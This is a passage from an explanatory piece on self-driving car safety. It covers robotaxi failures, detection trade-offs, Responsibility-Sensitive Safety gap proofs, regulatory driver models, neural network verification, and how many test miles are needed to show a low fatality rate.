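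Other safeguards failed from the same cause. Power cuts at Waymo's facilities had already forced it to start recalling cars at about 3 pm. Fire crews and police could call a hotline to have a car moved, but KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers had to call it 31 times, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. At a city hearing described by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote assistants may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately.

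Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they ask for help less often. These changes address a cause the company now knows about. On 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

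### False alarms and misses

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, while many of Waymo's cars waited at junctions they could have crossed. Making a car more cautious reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. The same trade-off applies to detecting people in the road, where a miss can kill a pedestrian and a false alarm can make the car brake and be hit from behind. In 2024, the year after the dragging, Cruise recalled its whole US fleet of 1,194 cars because, as Smart Cities Dive reported, they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from the rear.

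A hypothetical detector gives every object ahead a score out of 100. Pedestrians average 70, and harmless objects, such as blowing bags, average 30. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The car brakes when an object's score exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Misses per 10,000 pedestrians | False alarms per 10,000 harmless objects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13 | 1,587 |
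| 50 | 228 | 228 |
| 60 | 1,587 | 13 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 prevents 215 misses but adds 1,359 false alarms. If the car encounters 100 harmless objects for every pedestrian, even a threshold of 50 produces more than two false alarms per pedestrian. Concern about false alarms like these led Uber to delay emergency braking by a second.

No rule based on the same scores can remove the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose a score occurs with probability *a* when a pedestrian is present and *b* when the object is harmless. Braking at that score adds *b* to the false alarm rate, and not braking adds *a* to the miss rate. Under any rule, each score therefore adds at least the smaller of *a* and *b* to the sum of the two rates, so the sum can be zero only if no score occurs in both cases. For the scores above, the lowest possible sum is 4.56 per cent, which the threshold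 of 50 achieves.

Better information can reduce the overlap. Averaging four independent scores would halve the standard deviation and cut each error rate at the threshold of 50 from 228 to about 0.3 per 10,000. But collecting the extra scores takes time, and a car at 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres in half a second. If the detector makes the same mistake in all four images, the average will also be wrong.

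The same conflict arises with redundant channels. Suppose each channel misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and gives false alarms for 1 per cent of harmless objects, all independently. If the car brakes when either of two channels detects a person, misses fall to 0.01 per cent but false alarms rise to about 2 per cent. If it brakes only when both detect one, misses rise to about 2 per cent and false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent. Following the majority of three channels reduces both rates to about 0.03 per cent, but errors with shared causes would make both rates higher.

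A developer therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss. If the developer considers hitting a pedestrian 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds about one in 1,000. The car would then stop for many shadows and plastic bags. It would also keep driving when the chance was one in 2,000, and in about one of every 2,000 such cases a person would be in the road.

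## Driving rules proved safe under stated assumptions

No detector is free of errors, but engineers can sometimes prove that a car will drive safely as long as its detections are correct. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the self-driving technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. They don't claim that it can avoid every accident, because a car with traffic on all sides can't stop other cars from swerving into it, and it could avoid ever being surrounded only by staying parked.

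RSS expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any crash you can without causing another. The first rule is the simplest and shows how the proofs work.

### The minimum following gap

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane and the leader suddenly brakes. The follower travels at speed *v* and the leader at speed *w*. The worst case depends on four more quantities:

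- *ρ*, the follower's response time;
- *a*, the most the follower may accelerate during that time;
- *b*, the weakest braking the follower will then apply; and
- *B*, the hardest the leader will brake.

During the response time, the follower covers at most *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. It then needs (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* to stop. The leader stops in *w*²/2*B*. The minimum safe gap is the difference between the two cars' total distances, or zero if that difference is negative:

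*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

The calculation only has to cover the gap at the start and the end of the manoeuvre. Under the RSS assumption that *b* is smaller than *B*, once the two cars are moving at the same speed, the leader is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

In this example, both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph). The follower has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s², and brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

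| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follower responds | 30 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5²/2 | 15.38 m |
| Follower brakes | 31.5²/8 | 124.03 m |
| Leader brakes | 30²/16 | −56.25 m |
| Minimum gap | | 83.16 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this from one moment to a whole journey by induction. Whenever the gap falls below *d*, the follower must start braking within the response time, at *b* or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. They divide the journey into stretches that each begin with a safe gap. There is no collision while the gap stays safe, and if it becomes too small, the definition of *d* guarantees that the follower can brake without hitting the leader. The next stretch begins when the gap is safe or the follower sets off again, so no stretch contains a collision, however long the journey lasts.

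### What caution costs

If the leader might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap grows to 94 metres. The table compares these gaps with the two-second rule and shows how many 4.5-metre cars one lane could carry per hour.

| Following rule at 30 m/s | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 60 m | 1,670 |
| RSS, leader brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,230 |
| RSS, leader brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 94 m | 1,090 |
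| RSS, leader may stop instantly | 139 m | 750 |

Tolerating worse behaviour by others therefore makes the road less useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to settle the values.

Large gaps also encourage other drivers to move into them. If one does so 40 metres ahead at the same speed, the rule requires the follower to brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.3 seconds, slowing it from 67 to 56 mph. A human driver would usually just ease off the accelerator.

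A developer can shorten the gap by promising stronger braking. If the follower always brakes at 6 m/s² or more, 42 metres is enough. But the promise has to hold with worn tyres and a full load, and harder braking gives the car behind less time to react.

### Four premises

The proof assumes that the car perceives the road correctly, has an accurate estimate of the road's grip, and follows the rule, and that other drivers stay within the assumed bounds.

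The follower can allow for small perception errors by keeping a slightly longer gap. If the measured gap could be 2 metres too long and the leader's measured speed 0.5 m/s too high, the follower needs about 4 metres more. But if the car fails to detect the leader, it has no gap to check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. They aim for one death per billion hours of driving and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. If two subsystems each failed once in 32,000 hours and were independent, they would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Shared causes, such as mud across both sensors, would make joint failures far more common.

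Other drivers may exceed the assumed bounds. If the follower keeps 83 metres back and the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the follower could hit it at 9.5 m/s (21 mph), but only if the follower first accelerates as hard as the rule permits and then brakes as weakly as it permits, at 4 m/s². Braking at 4.4 m/s² would prevent the collision. A leader that runs into a stalled lorry stops faster than any brakes could stop it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can reply that a driver who made reasonable assumptions is not to blame, which may settle who pays for the damage but doesn't protect the passengers.

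Slippery roads matter most when the two cars have different grip. If neither can brake harder than 2 m/s², a gap of 38 metres is enough, so 83 metres is ample. But if the follower is on ice and the leader is on dry tarmac, the follower needs 207 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different parameter values for wet roads, ice and snow, but the car still has to recognise the ice before it needs to brake, and black ice looks much like a wet road.

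A car may also fail to obey the rule because of a bug or a broken brake, faults that RSS leaves to ISO 26262. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises a more basic objection, that Mobileye had not written its rules in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences rigorously. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers this objection for motion along a lane. It proves that cars following the rule don't collide, and checks the proof with KeYmaera X, a program for reasoning about systems that combine continuous movement with separate decisions. It then translates the model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof. This rules out mistakes in the algebra or the translation, but the proof still assumes that the brakes work.

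### Assumptions in a standard

The engineering association IEEE's 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider in a safety model such as RSS. When one car follows another, one of these would be how hard the car in front might brake. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains why the assumptions need limits, using the example of a pedestrian who could jump sideways into the road at any moment. A car that always allowed for this could hardly drive past anyone. The standard therefore covers only behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable".

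A developer still has to choose values for the assumptions. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to find suitable values, update them as a traffic situation changes, and check them against the model's output. Two companies could follow the standard and choose different braking rates for the same lead vehicle, such as 8 and 10 m/s². But an assessor could see both figures and compare them with records of real braking, which is much harder when an assumption is hidden in a company's software.

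### The model driver in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways. The original text, reproduced by Lexploria, requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. With the values used above, RSS would require 32.6 metres at that speed. The 26.7-metre gap would satisfy the RSS formula only if the car could always brake at about 4.7 m/s².

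The regulation also has to account for drivers who cut in so closely that nobody could avoid hitting them, and it does so with simulated human drivers. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a European Commission publication, describes two models meant to represent a "competent and careful" driver. They separate preventable situations, in which the automated system must avoid a collision, from unpreventable ones, in which it can only make the collision less severe.

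*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the models. The first starts to react when a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds. The second model predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the threat.

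Suppose a car that is 10 m/s slower starts to cut in. Under the first model, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts and by another 9.5 metres before the speeds match, so the model needs a gap of 21 metres. The benchmark therefore counts a collision as preventable if the other car starts 25 metres ahead, but not if it starts 15 metres ahead. An automated system that reacted in 0.2 seconds would need only 11.5 metres and could avoid both collisions, but the benchmark would not require it to avoid the second.

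Olleja and colleagues tested the models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. In each one, a slower car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. They reconstructed the events and replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

| | First model | Second model |
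|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the volunteer | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the volunteer | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Under the first model, an automated car would thus be excused for some crashes that ordinary people avoided. The second may be too strict, since it sometimes brakes for a small sideways movement that a careful person would ignore. In five events, it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer did. The sample excludes drivers recorded as distracted, which makes the volunteers look better. But two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and the researchers think the group drove no better than average.

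### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

RSS is easy to analyse because people wrote it as a formula. For a learned planner, engineers have to analyse the trained network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define neural network verification as showing that a property of the output holds for *every* input in a chosen set. For an image classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by no more than a small amount.

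Most tools calculate the range of a network's possible outputs. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next adds the results. The output is 2*x*₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a tool that tracks only the range of each number calculates a range of −2 to 2 for both intermediate results, and adds these to get −4 to 4 for the output. If the safe limit were 3, the tool couldn't confirm that the network is safe, even though it is.

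More careful tools track how the numbers depend on one another. Others split the set of inputs into smaller pieces until they reach a definite answer, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the network's size. The standard programs also have to fit the network's weights and the bounds in the memory of a single graphics processor.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on a contest between seven tools. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is less impressive than its size suggests, because some of the problems for that network involved changing only a single pixel. Another set of problems tested whether an indoor robot would still recognise an object if its camera moved by a hundredth of a millimetre. In one set, which required a controller to be safe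 across its whole range of states, the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

The tools can also be wrong. Under the stricter scoring, three of them gave 62 incorrect or unsupported answers, though 55 came from a tool that samples inputs rather than proving anything. Some reported violations occurred on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that tools that check a network's actual code, including the rounding, solved fewer than a tenth of the problems involving whole networks.

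No amount of computing power could prove that a network detects every pedestrian, because nobody has mathematically defined the set of all images that contain one. One approach is to have a second network generate the images. In one of the contest's benchmarks, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tool must prove that another network estimates that distance correctly. The proof covers a continuous range of scenes, but only those the generator can produce, at a resolution of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

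Proving that a car stays safe over time also requires a model of how it moves. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a neural-network car-following controller with five layers of 20 neurons each. The car ahead slows at about 2 m/s², and the following car starts 79 to 100 metres behind it. One tool took about three seconds to prove that the following car would keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. By comparison, the RSS proof covers any starting speed, harder braking and a journey of any length. Sasaki and colleagues note that the methods still cannot handle very large networks.

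### A guard around a learned planner

Engineers can check what a planner proposes instead of verifying the planner itself. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites earlier work on the simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over whenever a complex one is about to do something unsafe.

For car-following, the learned planner might propose an acceleration ten times a second. The guard calculates *d* from the current speeds. If the gap is at least *d*, the guard accepts any proposal up to 3 m/s². Otherwise it brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The RSS proof applies however large the planner's network is, because the proof covers anything the follower does within the acceleration limit until it has to respond. The check and the braking delay must together take no longer than the half-second response time.

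This guard enforces only the rule about following, so it would not stop the car from running a red light. It also needs the position of the vehicle ahead. If it gets that position from the planner's own software and the software misses a lorry, neither the guard nor the planner will react to it. A separate radar would help, but it would also cause more false alarms and needless braking.

A guard can also show when the assumptions are wrong. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model to measure how closely simulated cars match the model. A similar monitor on the road could record every lead car that braked harder than the assumed limit of 8 m/s², so the developer could check whether that limit was realistic.

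### One network from camera to steering

In an end-to-end design, one network turns camera images directly into steering or a planned path. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, give the main argument for this design: when developers train each stage separately, errors in one stage can compound in the next, as they did in the Tempe crash.

But an end-to-end design may also remove the list of objects, distances and speeds that a guard checks. Some end-to-end systems still produce such a list, but their steering may not depend on it. The guard therefore needs its own sensing, which brings back some of the software the single network was meant to replace. The guard's job is easier, though, because it has to detect solid objects in the car's path but doesn't have to identify them.

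Ghalan and colleagues tried to verify end-to-end steering directly. They trained four small neural networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, to keep a simulated car in its lane at a constant 20 mph. At each point on the road, they blended a clear image with one taken in fog, at night or in low sun. A single number *s* set the strength of the disturbance, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full). A verifier could then calculate how far the steering might drift at every strength, without driving the car again.

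They also had to decide how much drift was dangerous. At speed *v*, a steering error of *δ* radians that lasts for *T* seconds moves a car with wheelbase *L* sideways by about

*y* = *v*²*T*²*δ*/2*L*

The simulated car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side. Ghalan and colleagues set the limit at 0.84 degrees, an angle at which the car would use up that space in about 1.9 seconds.

The calculation identified conditions in which networks trained only on clear images failed. It also found no failure in one network at the strengths the researchers had captured, but that network's worst case lay between those strengths. Testing only at the captured strengths could have missed the problem, though Ghalan and colleagues describe their evidence of such failures as preliminary.

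They point out that testing ten strengths at each of 133 points on one road would give 10¹³³ combinations, while their method took minutes. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the method checks each image separately. Running the network on ten strengths of each image would take only 1,330 runs, though it would still miss the strengths in between.

The guarantee covers blended images, which may not look like real half-strength fog. It leaves out rain, because the simulator draws rain partly at random and two images can't represent it. The permitted steering error also depends on how long the error lasts, which the researchers estimated from driving on one of their two roads. If errors lasted as long at 60 mph, the permitted error would be one-ninth as large, or less than a tenth of a degree.

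## What test miles can show about rare failures

The most direct way to find out how often a car's sensors will miss the vehicle ahead is to drive the car and count the failures. A proof that the car keeps a safe gap cannot establish that rate. Developers have to drive further to measure rarer failures.

### The failure-free distance

Suppose that deaths happen independently of one another, at an average rate of *A* per mile. The number of deaths in *n* miles then follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly *k* deaths as

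*P*(*k*) = e⁻ᴬⁿ(*An*)ᵏ / *k*!

The chance of no deaths at all is e⁻ᴬⁿ. Let *A* be the highest rate that a regulator will accept, and let *α* be the largest acceptable chance that a fleet with exactly that rate gets through the whole test without a death, by luck. Setting e⁻ᴬⁿ equal to *α* gives the distance the fleet must drive:

*n* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

If *α* is 5 per cent, −ln(*α*) is about 3, so the fleet must drive three times the average distance between deaths. Statisticians call this a test at 95 per cent confidence, because a fleet worse than the limit would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. Passing does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance the fleet is safe enough.

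Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years. In Britain, where the death rate is lower, at one per 192 million miles, the cars would have to drive 575 million miles.

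Even a very safe fleet could fail this test through bad luck. Allowing one death makes the test fairer but longer, because a fleet at the limit could now pass with either no deaths or one. The distance must satisfy e⁻ᴬⁿ(1 + *An*) = 0.05, which makes *An* equal to 4.74 and the distance about 435 million miles.

| Deaths allowed | Distance | Chance of passing if twice as safe as the limit | Chance of passing if ten times as safe |
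|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 435 million miles | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 964 million miles | 57% | Over 99% |

A developer whose cars were twice as safe as human drivers would therefore fail the shortest test nearly four times out of five.

### Measuring a rate and comparing it

Passing any of these tests shows only that the death rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure the rate to within 20 per cent. If a test produces *x* deaths, chance alone makes that number vary by about √*x*, and the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96√*x*. For that margin to be 20 per cent of *x*, *x* has to be 96. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

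They also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were 20 per cent safer than human drivers. They allowed a 5 per cent chance of passing a fleet that was no safer than human drivers, and required an 80 per cent chance of recognising one that was 20 per cent safer. That would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Over that distance, human drivers would average 124 deaths and the automated cars 99, a difference just large enough to meet both requirements. For cars only 5 per cent safer, the distance is 215 billion miles.

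The same formula gives 51 billion test miles for cars that are 10 per cent safer, the point at which Kalra and Groves would release them. A 100-car fleet would need more than 2,000 years to drive that far. Cars that drove 1 per cent of all American miles would need less than two years, but they would already be in widespread use. A regulator following the early-release policy would have to approve the cars without this evidence and use their first years on the road to check whether the approval was right.

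A larger fleet can drive the required miles sooner, though the number of miles stays the same. A thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in 15 months, but the public would share the road with all of them before anyone knew whether they were safe enough.

Kalra and Paddock describe their figures as optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. If testing a fleet against the 2013 rate took a decade, the human rate might have fallen further by then.

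### The same formula in ISO 21448

An annex to ISO 21448 uses −ln(*α*)/*A* to convert an acceptance criterion into a test distance for an automatic emergency brake. Suppose the criterion allows one needless emergency stop per 2 million miles, a limit based on how often people cause rear-end collisions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the brake meets it, the test cars must drive 6 million miles without a needless stop.

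If the car brakes needlessly before then, it fails the test. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the developer may have to modify the system, depending on how severe the event could have been, and must then start a new test rather than extend the old one. Suppose the developer planned a test that allowed no failures, had one, and extended the test to the distance that allows one. A system exactly at the limit would have two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing would rise from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Further extensions would raise it again.

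Restarting the test after each modification has a similar weakness. If ten successive modifications don't improve a system at the limit, it still has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten tests. An assessor therefore needs to know about the failed tests as well as the successful one.

### The argument from aircraft software

Software engineers had already met this problem with aircraft, where regulators wanted some equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

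They also examined the common shortcut of plotting how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs and then extending the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

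Testing first finds the bugs that cause errors most often, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a perfect record is worth to someone with no other information. Suppose an observer initially regards every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees the program run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

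*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million. An observer must see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of another billion.

Road deaths are a less extreme case. At 30 mph, the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3 million hours. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for anything better than one failure per 10 million hours, so a car four times as safe as a human driver would just qualify. Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours is 100 times stricter than that threshold, and demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours of driving without a death.

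*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Certifiers of aircraft software rely largely on evidence that developers followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that there is still little hard evidence of how well such practices work. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing somebody is willing to pay for. Littlewood and Strigini reject the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

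### What the formula assumes

The calculations assume a constant failure rate, independent failures, test roads that match later use, and unchanged software. Real driving departs from all four.

The danger varies from one mile to the next. This alone doesn't invalidate the Poisson model, because adding Poisson counts from safe and dangerous roads gives another Poisson count. But the average rate has to stay the same, so the fleet must meet the same mix of roads, traffic and weather in testing as in service. Butler and Finelli point out that if the rate also changes over time, for example because sensors age, engineers would have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing.

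Suppose a fleet tests only in dry weather, where it causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. In service, a tenth of its driving is on snow, where it causes 20. Its overall rate is then

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.18

deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. Yet it has a 58 per cent chance of completing 275 million dry miles without a death. If the test had included the right amount of snow, the chance would have been about one in 400. The developer can match the test to conditions it knows about, but not to those it has never thought of.

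Failures may also come in clusters. A faulty map update could make many cars misjudge the same junction on the same day, much as the San Francisco power cut stopped many Waymo cars at once. If deaths always came in groups of ten but the average death rate stayed at the human level, the groups would be a tenth as frequent as single deaths would be. The chance of driving 275 million miles without a death would then rise from 5 to 74 per cent, and restoring 95 per cent confidence would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. Groups of ten are an extreme example, but even pairs would raise the 5 per cent chance to 22 per cent.

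Test cars often carry an operator who takes over when something looks wrong. This protects the public but makes failures harder to count, because engineers must work out what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. A safety monitor that brakes automatically causes the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to use recorded data to estimate what would have happened without braking, and the estimate depends on their model of how other road users would have behaved.

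The records may not contain enough detail either. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes, two false alarms and two misses. If the log shows only the total number of mistakes, an assessor might try to make cautious assumptions about what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad show that such attempts can still produce dangerously optimistic claims about the monitor's reliability.

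Takeovers, unlike crashes, are frequent enough to reveal a trend, but their number can fall sharply because engineers have fixed common, minor problems while a rare and deadly one remains. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted a trend to takeovers in 51 months of Waymo's public tests. In their later work, they recommend using such forecasts to plan a test programme, but not to decide whether a car is safe.

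The fourth assumption fails whenever the developer improves the car. If a 100-car fleet receives new software every month, it drives about 1.8 million miles on each version, less than 1 per cent of the distance needed. Adding up the miles from all versions is justified only if the latest is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

### What prior knowledge can add

The zero-failure formula leaves out what the developer knew before the test. Two cars that drive the same number of miles without a failure get the same result, even if one has a verified backup brake and the other has no backup. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and these probabilities together are called the prior. The assessor then adjusts them according to how likely the test results would be at each rate.

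When a test produces few or no failures, the adjusted probabilities depend heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the claim that a car is no more deadly than a human driver. Suppose that, before any road tests, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver, but knows nothing about how dangerous it might be if that belief is wrong.

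The most pessimistic prior makes the good car only just good enough, at exactly 100 times as safe as a person. It makes the bad car only just worse than a person, since a much more dangerous car would soon reveal itself by killing someone. Let *p* be the human death rate, *g* the rate 100 times lower, and *c* the assessor's initial confidence. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are

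*c* / (1 − *c*) × e⁽ᵖ⁻ᵍ⁾ⁿ

The initial odds are 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The odds therefore have to rise by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance.

Most of the confidence comes from the prior. Zhao and colleagues give results for initial confidence of 10 and 90 per cent, and the other rows come from the same formula.

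| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times as safe | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with even odds that the vehicle meets the safety target needs almost as many test miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, while one who starts at 95 per cent already has the required confidence and needs no test. Assessors who know little still need a long test, but under this method anyone who relies on a shorter one must state the prior belief that justifies it, so others can challenge it.

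After a single death, an assessor who started at 90 per cent confidence would need about 1.56 billion miles by the same method, instead of 69 million. The increase is so large because Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a good car is almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles, and a death in testing would be extremely unlikely if that were true. If they assumed that a good car could be at most 100 times as safe as a human driver, the distance would be about 500 million miles. Once a death has occurred, the assumed best case therefore matters as much as the assumed confidence.

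A developer's record might justify 90 per cent confidence that an untested car is 100 times as safe as a person. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90 per cent. But the developer would have to know that all eight earlier designs were 100 times as safe as people, and demonstrating this for one of them would take 27.5 billion death-free miles. The designs would also have to be similar enough for the comparison to make sense, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

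Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source of prior confidence, a separate safety system simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods. Such a system might stop the car without using any learned component. If it covered nearly all the dangerous failures of the main software, it could justify considerable confidence in the whole car. But, like the guard around a learned planner, it would need its own sensing. It would also have to choose a safe response. The Cruise robotaxi failed to do this when it started moving again to pull over while a woman was trapped beneath it. A high prior is therefore easier to defend for a shuttle on a simple route than for a robotaxi in a busy city.

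### Carrying evidence across an update

A software update may remove one danger and introduce another. For example, retraining a network to cope with snow may make it worse at recognising cyclists. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be running the repaired software for a long time.

If engineers were certain that the new version was no worse than the old one, every old mile would count towards the new version. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when engineers are less sure. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and engineers were 90 per cent confident beforehand that it was 100 times as safe as a human driver. The goal is again to be 95 per cent confident that the new version is no more deadly than a human driver.

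| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The old version needed only 69 million miles from the start, far fewer than the last figure, because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in its design. For the new version, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse, and under the most pessimistic prior, if it is worse, it is unacceptable. If the original grounds for confidence still apply, for example because the update leaves a simple safety system untouched, the assessor should use them directly. The same calculation applies when a developer moves the same car to a new city.

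A developer can strengthen the claim that an update is harmless by keeping the change small and confined to one part of the software. The developer can also run both versions on the same recorded journeys and examine every difference in their decisions. The recordings are less informative after the point where the new version would have driven differently, because other road users might have reacted differently. Littlewood and Strigini add that gradual improvement is convincing only when engineers understand how the parts affect one another. A network trained to steer directly from camera images meets this condition poorly.

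### Claims within reach

Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so developers can learn about them much sooner. Kalra and Paddock compared all three, using the American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Their time estimates are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
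|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

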